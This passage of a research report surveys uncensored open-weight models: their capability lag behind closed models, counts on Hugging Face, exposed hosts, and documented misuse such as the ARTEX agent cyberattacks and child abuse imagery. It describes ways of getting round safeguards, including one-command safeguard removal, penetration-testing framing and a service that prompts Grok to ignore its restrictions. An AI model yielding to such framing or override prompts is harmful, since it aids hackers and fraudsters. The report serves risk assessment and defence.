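The definition of lag also matters. yaroslavvb measures it as the time between an open-weight model's release and the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model when GLM-5.2 came out scored 60. A short lag can therefore accompany a large gap in ability, especially just after closed models have made a big jump. Edwards and Emberson's four-month lag corresponds to 8 points on their index, about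 the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

For hacking, a lag of about six months, give or take two, seems a fair working estimate. It is less clear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI found a shorter lag in cyber than in 2025, while Epoch AI's estimate for general ability rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

### Biology

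There is less evidence on biology, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other fields. SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology tasks, as it did on cyber tasks. The gap on general science questions is also small, but every model scores above 90% on that test, so it doesn't distinguish well between them.

OpenAI found that a deliberately altered version of its gpt-oss-120b fell short of "High" capability in biology, but that result is also out of date. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored almost 11 points higher than gpt-oss-120b on Epoch AI's index of general ability, which is more than the 8 points separating open from closed models. OpenAI's result is therefore weak evidence of what an altered version of a current model could do.

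A model that won't refuse is thus about as easy to get for biology as for hacking. It is harder to establish how much the model would help, since a novice may not spot the mistakes in a laboratory plan. CAISI's biology safeguards test measures how often and in how much detail a model answers, but not whether the answers are correct.

### What the lag implies for 2027

The strongest closed model in these comparisons is GPT-6 Astra, which completed nine of ten scenarios in Irregular's tests, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI rated it "Critical" in cybersecurity in September 2026. If open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months, as AISI found, one of similar ability would appear between January and April 2027, or in May using CAISI's longest estimate of eight months. These dates are extrapolated from past releases, and such a model might still need a server. A version for home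 computers would follow by about September 2027, based on Epoch AI's older finding about consumer hardware.

Such a model might also be less reliable than the closed one it matches. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, whereas the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. Open-weight models may therefore first succeed at a task some time before they can do it reliably. Low reliability may not matter to an attacker who can keep trying, because with a one-in-ten chance of success, seven independent attempts give about a 52% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52). On a real network, unlike the simulated one, defenders might notice the failed attempts.

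The extrapolation may not hold. AISI cautioned in July that its figures do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the recent jumps in capability made by closed models. GLM-5.3 has since nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, four months after Mythos Preview was announced, but the jump to GPT-6 Astra may be harder to copy.

The estimate also holds only if someone keeps publishing the weights of such models. Z.ai held GLM-5.3 back for two weeks for extra safety testing, and a company or government could delay a release for much longer. But open-weight developers could catch up sooner by training on the outputs of closed models. The measured lag would also shrink if closed developers spent longer testing their models before release, even if open-weight developers worked no faster.

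## How many such models are in circulation, and where do they run?

Counts of uncensored models on Hugging Face range from about 3,500 to 12,400. They differ mainly because only some include copies and because researchers disagree about what makes a model uncensored. Neither the listings nor the download figures show how many people use the models. Internet scans find some of the computers that run open-weight models, but only those reachable from the public internet.

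### Three ways to count listings

All three main studies count repositories. A repository is a Hugging Face page that usually holds the files of a single model.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study by an AI security company, has the most detailed count. 10a Labs searched Hugging Face with 55 keywords, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and went through everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. This turned up 17,727 candidate repositories. An AI model, GPT-5, sorted them and rejected 30% as false hits. The remaining 12,360 date from January 2024 to early March 2026:

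- 3,471 originals, whose makers deliberately altered a model's safety behaviour
- 8,164 repackaged copies, mostly compressed for home computers
- 547 merges, which blend uncensored models with others
- 178 datasets that people can use to train such models

Without the datasets, the total is 12,182. Nobody checked GPT-5's decisions against human judgement, so the error rate is unknown.

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) searched names, tags and descriptions for terms such as "uncensored", "unfiltered" and "roleplay", and had found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts by 9 September 2025. Sokhansanj filtered out other kinds of AI, such as image generators, but did not check whether each remaining model had lost its safeguards. A role-play model can match the search and still refuse harmful requests. If 30% of these repositories were false hits, as in the 10a Labs search, about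 6,000 would remain.

A keyword search also misses models that aren't described as uncensored. To find these, Lin and colleagues linked 17,104 candidate models to the models and datasets from which people had built them, then trained a classifier on 2,436 labelled examples. If a model's page doesn't mention safeguards but lists a training dataset full of toxic content, the classifier can still flag the model as probably uncensored. This method produced the count of 11,598 models mentioned earlier, using data up to July 2025. The classifier sorted about 99% of the labelled examples correctly, compared with 74% for keyword matching. It probably does worse on ordinary listings, because the labelled examples were fairly clear cases.

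Lin and colleagues have a higher total than Sokhansanj despite counting earlier, partly because they include models that never had safeguards.

### Reconciling the counts

WXXI News reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered by one method, up from about 600 in 2024. Transformer, an AI news publication, reported in July that there were more than 6,500 models under three labels. The Irish Times quoted the developer of a popular tool for removing safeguards, who said people had used it to create more than 3,500 models.

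| Source | Date of count | What it includes | Method | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Text models without safeguards, including copies | Links between models and datasets | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Text models with matching labels, including copies | Keywords | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Originals only | Keywords, then GPT-5 | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Originals, copies, merges and datasets | Keywords, then GPT-5 | 12,360 |
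| WXXI News | May 2026 | Models altered by one method | Hugging Face listings | Over 6,000 |
| The Irish Times | May 2026 | Models made with one tool | The developer's own figure | Over 3,500 |
| Transformer | July 2026 | Models under three labels | Labels | Over 6,500 |

The press counts are lower than the 10a Labs total because they cover only some methods or labels, so the gap isn't evidence that models have disappeared. The counts of 6,000 in May and 6,500 in July may not cover the same labels either, so the difference between them doesn't measure two months of growth.

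The developer's figure of 3,500 is also plausible. The 10a Labs data imply that people had made roughly 830 originals with the tool by early March. At the same pace, they would have made about 1,300 by late May, or about 4,400 repositories if each original had an average number of copies. The developer's figure falls between these two estimates, possibly because it includes some of the copies.

*Learning From the Best* (2026) found 2,669,509 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 28 February 2026. The 12,182 uncensored models in the 10a Labs count are about 0.5% of that total. Their share of language models must be higher, because Hugging Face also hosts image, speech and other kinds of models.

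### Do the models really comply?

Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models and five unmodified ones on 50 unsafe prompts, because a model's label doesn't prove that it will answer harmful requests. The prompts covered subjects such as fraud, disinformation and instructions for crimes. On average, the unmodified models complied with 19.2% of the prompts and the modified ones with 80.0%. These figures count vague or partial answers as compliance. Only about 3% of the modified models' responses were errors or nonsense.

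Some publications, including the 10a Labs study, give the second figure as 74.1%. That number comes from Sokhansanj's September 2025 preprint, which reported 18.8% for unmodified models and used a different AI model to grade the answers. For the journal version, Sokhansanj compared five possible graders with his own judgement of 300 responses. The preprint's grader matched his judgement of compliance 89.0% of the time, while GPT-5, the grader used for the journal version, matched it 99.7% of the time. The change of grader could easily explain the six-point difference, and 80.0% is the better figure.

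In the preprint, the modified models answered between 35% and 96% of the prompts. The least compliant of them answered fewer than one of the unmodified models, which answered 41%. Lin and colleagues tested a sample of 84 uncensored models and found that 69% of responses contained no stock refusal phrase, compared with 23% for models with safeguards. Their measure is cruder, because a nonsensical answer also contains no refusal. In both studies, models listed as uncensored complied far more often than ordinary ones, though many still refused some requests.

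### Growth after removal became automatic

In November 2025, a new tool made it possible to remove a model's safeguards with one command. According to 10a Labs, people published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before that and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The later period accounts for roughly 44% of all the originals in the study.

The tool probably caused much of this increase, but not all of it. In early 2026 it accounted for 54% of the 338 new originals a month. People made the other 155 or so in other ways or without naming their method, and that is well above the earlier average. The earlier average covers nearly two years, so it is probably lower than the rate just before the tool appeared.

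The number of makers grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. Most makers (61%) published only one uncensored model. Those who used the new tool were more likely to publish again than those who retrained models on examples without refusals, and they published more models on average (4.6 compared with 2.1).

The share of new uncensored repositories based on Chinese models rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and has since stayed close to half. 10a Labs attributes this to the wide availability of Alibaba's Qwen models rather than to a preference for Chinese technology. The most prolific makers alter whatever good open-weight models are available, so if one developer stopped publishing weights, these makers would probably switch to another model family.

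### Why takedowns rarely remove a model

Redistributors take the public files of a model that someone else has modified, compress them into formats that run on ordinary computers, and publish the results under their own accounts. Redistribution is largely separate from removing safeguards, since only 24% of the people who remove safeguards also repackage models. Some redistributors take requests from users. The busiest has a public request system with about 3,000 discussions and automates much of the work.

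10a Labs found an average of 2.4 repackaged copies for each original, but a few popular makers raise that average. One maker's 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies, or more than nine each. Without that maker, the overall average falls to 1.9. Companies also add to the total. One commissioned an uncensored model from a well-known maker, and other people then published 73 copies of it.

Deleting the original page leaves these copies in place. Suppose a platform has a 90% chance of finding and deleting each listing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one listing survives is 27% if a model has two copies besides the original (1 − 0.9³), and 65% if it has nine (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The 90% is an assumption, not a measured rate, and is probably too high for copies with new names.

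Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models they identified on Hugging Face had also been copied to at least one of five other hosting platforms, where Hugging Face cannot delete them.

One account with 936 repackaged models disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data. 10a Labs says the models persist elsewhere as copies but does not say how many. Some models may well have vanished, especially obscure ones that nobody else had copied.

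Repackaging is much more concentrated than production. Three accounts made 52% of the repackaged copies, while the 22 busiest makers produced 31% of the originals. Acting against a few repackagers would therefore remove more listings than acting against as many makers. It would also make new models harder for ordinary users to run until someone else took over, which might not take long because much of the work is automated.

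### Downloads are not people

The developer of the removal tool also told the newspaper that people had downloaded models made with it 13 million times, an average of about 3,700 downloads per model. That total doesn't mean that 13 million people have one of these models.

A download count records how often people or programs fetch a model's files. The same person may try several models, or download one again for a new computer. A rented cloud server may download the files each time it starts. Most uncensored models are small, and *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of how people use open language models, says that bots and automated software tests inflate the counts, particularly for small models.

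Other factors make the download counts too low. Someone can download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers, or pass it on without using Hugging Face again. The role-play service mentioned earlier, with 14,000 active users, may have needed only one download. Sokhansanj found no download figures for 837 of the 8,608 repositories.

If people, rather than bots and servers, make 60% of the 13 million downloads, and each person makes ten, there are 780,000 downloaders. If people make only 20% of the downloads and each makes 20, there are 130,000. Both sets of assumptions are invented, though neither is absurd. The two estimates differ by a factor of six, and neither accounts for shared copies.

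Totals also depend heavily on which models a study includes. Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads across all the repositories. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads for each of their 11,598 models, or about 179 million in total. Ten models account for 85 million of those downloads, and the most downloaded of these are general-purpose models whose developers released them without safeguards. Most people who downloaded those were probably not looking for an uncensored model.

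One popular version of Qwen with its safeguards intact had 38.4 million downloads when Sokhansanj collected the data, almost as many as all 8,608 repositories together. Uncensored models are therefore a small but not negligible part of open-weight use.

The downloads are also concentrated, with five accounts receiving 60.6% of them and 20 receiving 85.8%. The abstract of *Uncensored AI in the Wild* attributes the 60% to the top 5% of accounts, which would be 65 accounts, not five. The 10a Labs study repeats the 5% and describes the 60% as a share of models rather than downloads.

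Download figures are better for showing trends than for counting users. *The ATOM Report* found that they correlate strongly with the other usage data available. Hugging Face has better records than it publishes, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) used this internal data, with duplicates removed, to study open models in general. The same data could produce a better estimate for uncensored models, but it couldn't show how people used them.

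### Mostly small models, run locally

Most uncensored models in circulation are much smaller than the ones that come closest to the best closed models in capability. In Sokhansanj's data, the most common model size is about 8 billion parameters, and the most common repository size is 15.8 gigabytes. A model of that size fits on a mid-range gaming graphics card. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, it needs about 4 gigabytes of memory and can run on an ordinary laptop.

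Few commercial services offered uncensored models in late 2025. In October, Sokhansanj found one uncensored model among 529 on a large marketplace for hosted models. More hosted services exist now, but most of the models in these counts still come in formats suited to home use.

Applications also give evidence of where the models run. 10a Labs found 1,643 projects on GitHub that use or recommend uncensored models, and classed a quarter of them as malicious. About 43% mention one popular program for running models on a personal computer, and 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. Another 110 projects connect a model to the messaging service Telegram, so their users may need only a phone.

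New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025. Growth began to accelerate in mid-2025, months before safeguard removal became automatic. 10a Labs concludes that the number of applications depends more on how easily people can install a model than on how many models exist. If so, the later jump in originals may have increased use relatively little, because many of the new models were near-duplicates of ones already available.

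### Exposed computers

The program that many of these projects mention normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. The owner can open it to the whole internet, deliberately or by mistake, by changing one setting. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, searched for computers open in this way with Censys, which scans the internet. Their paper, *Silent Brothers*, reports 175,108 such computers, or hosts, in 130 countries over 293 days.

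Far fewer hosts were open at any one time. The researchers saw 36% of the hosts only once, while about 23,000 hosts produced most of the observations. Home internet addresses can change, so one computer may also appear as several hosts. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) describes another scan, by the company Mysterium VPN, which found 36,769 exposed AI services. Only 2% of them had a login check. The lower count of services doesn't show a decline, because the SentinelLABS total includes every host that appeared over nearly ten months.

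By one classification, 56% of the hosts were on the networks of telephone and internet companies, which serve homes as well as businesses. By another, 32% were on telecom or residential networks and 32% were with the largest cloud companies. About 30% of the hosts were in China and 20% in the United States, according to a Reuters story carried by Newsmax, *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026).

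Most of these hosts have no known connection with uncensored models. The scan counted computers running any open-weight model, and the most common were ordinary families such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma. The researchers found at least 201 hosts, about one in 870, with a standard system prompt (instructions a model receives before the user's request) that told the model to ignore its safeguards.

That percentage is a minimum, because the researchers could read system prompts for only about a quarter of the models they observed. It also measures something different from the Hugging Face counts, because a host can give such a prompt to an ordinary model, which may still refuse. An uncensored model doesn't need the prompt, so a host running one could easily be missing from the 201.

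Newsmax reports a much higher figure, with 7.5% of the visible system prompts potentially enabling harmful activity such as hacking, fraud or harassment. Prompts were visible for a quarter of the models observed, so this is about 1.9% of all the models. The true share would be 1.9% if none of the hidden prompts were harmful, and about 77% if all of them were. It would be 7.5% if the hidden prompts resembled the visible ones, but the scan can't show whether they do.

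The 7.5% is a share of models with visible prompts, and many hosts hold two or three models, so 7.5% of the 175,108 hosts, or about 13,000, is not a valid count of harmful computers. The models in that share are also only potentially harmful, since a prompt that sets up a hacking assistant may belong to a security tester.

A prompt also does not show who is using the computer. Strangers can send requests to an exposed host without the owner's knowledge, and SentinelLABS warns that criminals could use such machines to write spam or fraudulent messages at the owner's expense. The owner of a computer used in a crime may therefore be a victim of it.

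### Machines that no scan can reach

Such a scan will not find someone who installs the program and keeps the default settings, because the computer doesn't answer requests from outside. It also misses computers that are offline or protected by a firewall. The hosts it does find belong to people who wanted to share a model or exposed one by mistake. A careful criminal has no reason to share a model and takes trouble to avoid exposing one.

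Nobody has a reliable figure for what share of the computers running the program are exposed. If the 175,108 exposed hosts are one in ten, there are about 1.75 million such computers in total, and if they are one in a hundred, there are about 17.5 million. The proportion running uncensored models could also be quite different among the private computers.

The counts of listings are also incomplete. 10a Labs did not cover private repositories, direct downloads or other model-sharing sites such as China's ModelScope. Hugging Face doesn't necessarily know who downloaded a model from its public pages. Some developers require a login to download their models, but Sokhansanj notes that third parties who republish them often don't.

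## What harmful use has been documented?

Investigators have linked open-weight models to crimes, most clearly to child sexual abuse imagery and a wave of cyberattacks in autumn 2026, but they have much less often shown that someone had removed a model's safeguards. Many attackers in the autumn wave seem to have needed only unmodified versions, which helped them if they described their work as security testing.

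The evidence for a given case can have one of three strengths:

- Identified: investigators have named the model, or the kind of model, behind an actual offence.
- Inferred: an offence took place and the circumstances point to an open-weight model, but nobody has named it.
- Supply or intent: someone offered, advertised or asked for a model, with no offence attached.

Even an identified model may still have had its safeguards, and investigators rarely say whether it did.

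### Child sexual abuse imagery

Modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse images, according to Casper and colleagues. They cite several sources, including 2024 work by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that works to stop child sexual abuse online. Besides removing refusals, people train models further and share them specifically for harmful uses. The evidence that modified open weights are a standard tool of serious crime is stronger here than in any other domain. However, it only shows which tools are most common, and doesn't show how many people use them.

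In May 2024 the US Justice Department announced charges against a Wisconsin man accused of making such images with Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator. Investigators learned of him only after Instagram reported his account for distributing the images, which he had apparently generated without anyone noticing.

Offenders also use closed models when the safeguards don't stop them. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* (2026) reports that in January 2026 users of a dark-web forum were sharing criminal images, including sexualised pictures of girls, and crediting Grok, xAI's hosted model. The evidence that Grok made the images is the users' own word, but they had little obvious reason to lie. If hosted tools have become easier to misuse since 2024, modified open models may now account for a smaller share of this material.

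For text, Lin and colleagues traced the models behind 188 AI websites found through seven online directories. Uncensored models powered 52 of the sites (28%), and most of those 52 offered the sexual role-play described earlier. These are live services with paying customers, so they are evidence of use as well as supply. However, the researchers identified which models the operators ran, not what each customer asked for, and much of this role-play is legal.

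### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a notice, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, about attackers who use AI agents. The agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributes the attacks' low cost largely to freely available hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell unauthorised access to other companies' models, usually closed ones. As reported, the agency didn't separate attacks that used open models from those that used resold access, or mention removed safeguards.

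*Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*, an account of the notice in the Brazilian newspaper Folha de Pernambuco, reports that some organisations' services went down and attackers broke into some systems. The NCSC found that the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses and that their tools gave them no abilities a typical attacker lacks. The tools did let them work faster, more persistently and more thoroughly at a low price. The agency believes ordinary good security would have prevented nearly everything it saw.

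The framework that has received the most attention is ARTEX, which a Chinese engineer published in July 2026 for testing network defences. It includes no AI model. The operator connects one and chooses a target, and a group of agents then plans the attack, carries it out and writes a report, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework*.

The best evidence on which models attackers connect to ARTEX comes from the FBI, which analysed copies that attackers controlled. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* quotes the bureau's alert of 13 November. Chinese models were the most common, and a family of DeepSeek models dominated. The FBI attributes this to their ability, relatively low cost and "lack of observable guardrails when framed for penetration testing".

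If a model already helps with anything labelled as a test, an attacker doesn't need to remove its refusals. CAISI saw much the same when it tested GLM-5.2.

Attackers who use an open-weight model don't necessarily run it on their own computers. DeepSeek also sells access to its models over the internet, and the FBI's finding is about who controlled the framework, not where the model ran. A hosting company may therefore hold records of some of these attacks. Vehent (2026) points out in *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* that closing accounts no longer stops attackers once they run a model themselves, but this doesn't show how many of them did.

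#### Individual attacks

The best-documented attacks hit South Korea. Seven financial institutions there disclosed breaches between late September and early October, and the FBI estimates that the attackers took data on about 67,000 people. The attackers found parts of the institutions' online systems that returned sensitive information, then changed the identifier in each request to collect one record after another. The security company CrowdStrike identified the attackers' tool, ARTEX, from configuration files and session histories it recovered from their infrastructure. Vehent describes the models in these campaigns as mid-range and open-weight, and does not suggest that anyone had modified them.

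Other attacks involved the same framework, ARTEX, but the public accounts don't name a model. Microsoft attributed one to a Chinese state-aligned group that compromised a cloud backup service and, through it, gained access to more than 2,250 downstream customers. In November Microsoft named several Chinese and North Korean state groups that had adopted ARTEX. CrowdStrike found that another Chinese group had used it to breach about 140 targets in 11 days.

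On 22 October, the European Commission detected an attack that reportedly disrupted its payroll, leave and medical reimbursement systems for more than ten days. Martin writes in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (2026) that the Commission said the hackers used an AI tool but did not identify it. Politico reported that the EU's cybersecurity team had identified the tool as ARTEX.

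It is reasonable to suppose that these cases involved an open-weight model, since DeepSeek was the main model in the copies the FBI examined, but this is only a guess. Between early October and early November, Amazon's decoy computers recorded ARTEX agents stealing the keys that customers use to pay for AI models. The thieves used the stolen keys to pay for the AI that searched for more keys. Some of those keys may well have given access to closed models.

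#### State hackers and malware that calls a model

Russian hackers adapt and retrain open models to suit their intelligence needs instead of building their own, according to the NCSC's annual review, as reported in ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. Retraining can weaken a model's refusals, even if the hackers don't intend it to. But the claim is general and doesn't link a particular model to a particular attack.

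A Ukrainian case from July 2025 does make that link. Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported malicious software in emails to government bodies. The software sent written instructions to Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and ran the commands it returned to collect information and documents from the computer. CERT-UA linked the software, with moderate confidence, to a Russian state group. The attackers used the model through Hugging Face's hosted service, so they gave up the privacy they could have had by running it themselves.

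Malicious software that uses a local model may come from researchers rather than criminals. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found ransomware that generated its code with the smaller of OpenAI's open-weight models. Researchers at New York University then explained that it was their prototype. Anyone counting incidents from ESET's announcement would have wrongly recorded it as a crime.

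#### Do most hackers use open models?

In July 2026 an expert told Axios (*AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*, 2026) that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT, because open models required considerable technical expertise and computing power. By November the FBI was warning that the ARTEX framework let people with minimal expertise run complex attacks on several targets at once. ARTEX may have removed much of the need for expertise, and hackers can use hosted Chinese models without a powerful computer.

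However, the FBI's evidence covers only the users of one framework, who may not resemble other hackers. Misuse of Claude and ChatGPT is also easier to document because their developers look for it. I think the autumn attacks show that open-weight models have become a normal tool for hackers, but not that hackers now use them more than closed ones.

The framework's developer took down the original page on 8 October, after reports of abuse, but copies and a commercial version continued to spread. By early November researchers could see more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels on the public internet, though some may belong to legitimate testers. Later that month a security company counted more than 130 variants.

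### Services that call themselves uncensored

Criminals who don't want to set up a model can rent access to one. *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*, by the security company ThreatDown, shows why the label "uncensored" is unreliable. In August 2026, ThreatDown examined a service whose operators promised that it would answer everything, with no filters. On a crime network, they described it as "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API".

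In the code that the website sends to visitors' browsers, ThreatDown found a list of the service's suppliers, with links to the pages where the operators top up their credit. Grok, rented from xAI, handled the ordinary chats. The service reached a Mistral model and Meta's Llama 3.3 through a company that routes requests to many models. Customers could also pay for what the service presented as Claude, though the code did not show how the operators obtained it.

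The operators added a block of text to every request telling Grok to ignore its restrictions, but removed nothing from the model itself. When ThreatDown asked the chatbot to drop its persona, it named Grok as the underlying model, which is weak evidence by itself but agrees with the code. So the customers were buying a jailbreak of a model that xAI could still monitor. The operators also used Llama on somebody else's servers, although they could have downloaded and modified it.

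The service advertised more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, or about eight messages per user. About 92 customers on the cheapest paid plan ($12.99 a month for roughly 200 messages) could have sent all 18,400 in a month. If the figures are accurate, most people probably tried the service only briefly. The service could have invented them, though, in which case they are not evidence of use.

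ThreatDown considers this kind of resale a mainstay of the criminal AI market, but some services seem to use open weights. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks traced one tool from hacking forums to Grok and another to Mixtral, an open-weight model, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral*.

Another subscription service appeared on a crime forum on 24 August 2026. Its seller claimed to have a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Sophos could not verify this claim and thought, with low confidence, that the service used Qwen. Sophos asked the cheapest version for a simple program to control someone else's computer and received source code, but did not run it. The test shows that the service answers such requests, but not whether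 the code works or whether anyone has used the service to commit a crime.

Other sellers offer discounted access to closed models without claiming to have changed them. One pooled accounts that came with free cloud credit and charged 5% to 15% of the official price for Claude. Security researchers told The Hacker News that a configuration mistake revealed the seller had 881 users (*Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access*, 2026). That figure is more reliable than an advertised total because the seller didn't mean to publish it. But some customers may only have wanted a discount, and anyone with a harmful request would still have to get past Claude's refusals.

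Much of this market seems fairly mundane. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) describes criminals who use AI to speed up routine work, such as drafting phishing messages, and who have not embraced fully autonomous hacking. The report dates from June, before the autumn attacks. Sellers also exaggerate in their advertisements, and Sophos warns in *AI in the underground* that it has not validated the abilities of the tools it lists.

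The main cases compare as follows. The last column grades the link to an open-weight model, whether or not anyone had modified it.

| Date | Case | Source | Model | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–2025 | Synthetic child sexual abuse images | Casper and colleagues | Modified open-weight image generators | Identified for the domain, not for each case |
| May 2024 | Charges against a Wisconsin man | US Justice Department | Open-weight image generator | Identified, but an allegation |
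| July 2025 | Malware sent to Ukrainian government bodies | CERT-UA | Open-weight, on a hosted service | Identified |
| January 2026 | Criminal images on a dark-web forum | Internet Watch Foundation | Closed, according to users | None: closed model |
| 2026 | Neo-Nazi chatbot | LBC | Uncensored | Supply and intent |
| August 2026 | "Uncensored" subscription | ThreatDown | Mainly closed, with a jailbreak | Supply, mislabelled |
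| August 2026 | Subscription on a crime forum | Markovic | Possibly open-weight | Supply |
| August–November 2026 | ARTEX attacks as a group | FBI, in The Vanguard USA | Mostly open-weight, no sign of modification | Identified for the group, not for each attack |
| September–October 2026 | South Korean financial institutions | Vehent | Open-weight, no sign of modification | Identified |
| October 2026 | European Commission | Martin | Not named | Inferred |

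### Fraud, extremism and weapons

In fraud cases, it is usually easier to show that criminals used AI than to identify the model. Amazon's decoys recorded a campaign that used live deepfakes (video altered in real time) to get past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges. The public account doesn't name the software, which could have been an open model, a commercial product or something the attackers built themselves.

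A provider's records of misuse can mislead. For example, Anthropic's data showed an 8.6% fall in the use of Claude for phishing messages. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, suggests that attackers have moved on to more significant uses. But they may instead be doing the same work with a model that Anthropic can't monitor.

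The extremism cases described earlier are evidence of supply or intent. The seller of the neo-Nazi chatbot removed a model's safeguards, but the evidence doesn't cover what buyers did with it. The alleged question in the pro-ISIS chat room shows intent at most.

The suspected misuse in biology that made news in September 2026 involved Claude, not an open-weight model. The Financial Times' test of an altered Llama model is evidence about supply rather than harmful use, because no offender was involved.

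### The 411 malicious applications

10a Labs classed 411 of the 1,643 GitHub projects in its study, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. It applied this label to software designed for hacking, fraud or generating malware, or for producing content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. The figure is a count of published programs, not criminal operations, and a language model sorted them in a single pass without any human check.

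The other 1,232 projects were labelled "ambiguous", meaning the software could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. They include ordinary-sounding programs for processing documents. The true number of malicious projects could be higher or lower than 411. If half of the 411 were mislabelled and the classifier missed none, about 206 projects would be malicious, or 13% of all projects. If a fifth were mislabelled but a tenth of the ambiguous projects were malicious, there would be about 452, or 28%.

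The 411 projects the study labels "explicitly malicious" must include many that are not hacking tools. The whole collection contains only 257 cybersecurity tools and nine malware generators, so even if all of these were malicious, 145 of the 411 would be something else. The number is probably higher, since some of the cybersecurity projects must belong to legitimate testers. Another 92 projects offer sexual role-play or stories, but counting all of them as malicious would still leave 53 from other categories.

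The malicious share was only 6% in the GitHub study by Lin and colleagues described earlier. The two studies cover different periods and use different definitions of malicious, so the gap isn't evidence that malicious projects became four times as common.

Publication also doesn't show how much a program is used. GitHub users can bookmark a project with a star, and the 1,643 projects had about 11,600 stars in total, an average of seven each. One developer's two hacking tools had 201 and 25 stars, while 109 projects built on a single maker's models had 4,264, more than a third of the total. The popular ones among those 109 tend to be Chinese-language chat programs. Stars are a poor measure of use, since a program with none could still help its author commit hundreds of frauds, but they suggest that hacking tools attract only part of the interest.

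Attackers can start using published code quickly. ARTEX appeared on GitHub in July 2026, and attackers were using it by August. 10a Labs had finished collecting data for its study by then, but a later search of the same kind would probably have missed ARTEX, because the study looked for projects that use or recommend an uncensored model and ARTEX works with whatever model its operator connects.

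## How much misuse goes unrecorded, and can it be estimated?

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much misuse of uncensored models goes unrecorded. Documented cases give a minimum, and researchers who study hidden crime have methods for estimating a total from incomplete records. But these methods depend on knowing how cases get into the records, which is mostly guesswork for AI misuse.

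### From crime to public record

The detection probability combines the chances that someone notices a case, recognises AI's role and records it. For a crime committed with an uncensored model to appear in a public count, someone must also identify the kind of model and someone must publish the case. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar funnel for AI incidents in general. Each stage favours some incidents over others, and these biases multiply. A dramatic case with an English-speaking victim is likely to reach a public count, while slow or diffuse harm usually isn't.

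The table follows 1,000 frauds that criminals wrote with a hosted closed model and 1,000 that they wrote with an uncensored model on their own computers. All the percentages are invented, and each is a share of the cases that passed the previous step.

| Step | Hosted closed model | Uncensored model on own computer |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the misuse | 20% (the provider) | 80% (victims) |
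| They link it to AI | 100% | 10% |
| They identify the kind of model | 100% | 10% |
| They report it | 50% | 50% |
| Someone publishes it | 20% | 50% |
| Share that becomes public | 2% | 0.2% |
| Public cases out of 1,000 | 20 | 2 |

Victims notice most of the frauds in the right-hand column, yet 20 of the 22 public cases involve the closed model. Someone who read only the public cases would conclude that fraudsters rarely use uncensored models, although in this example they use them half the time.

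If victims noticed every fraud, the expected number of public cases in the right-hand column would rise only from 2 to 2.5. If investigators could identify the model in half of the AI frauds instead of a tenth, it would rise from 2 to 10.

Displacement would also distort the record. If the criminals switched to uncensored models for 500 of the hosted frauds, public cases would fall from 22 to 13, even though the number of frauds would stay the same.

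### Proving that an attacker used AI

In May 2026 Sophos found an attacker in a customer's network using about a dozen AI agents to write and test malware. The agents produced nearly 80 modules and tested more than 70 ways of evading security software. The attacker later deployed ransomware and stole data. According to Sophos' *AI Security 2026*, analysts found no sign of AI in the malware itself and could prove that AI was involved only because the attacker had left the development tools on a device they could examine.

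If the attacker had developed the malware at home, Sophos would have seen only the finished version. Anthropic might still have had a record of the work, because one of the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5. If the attacker had instead used an uncensored model on their own computer, no provider would have had a record.

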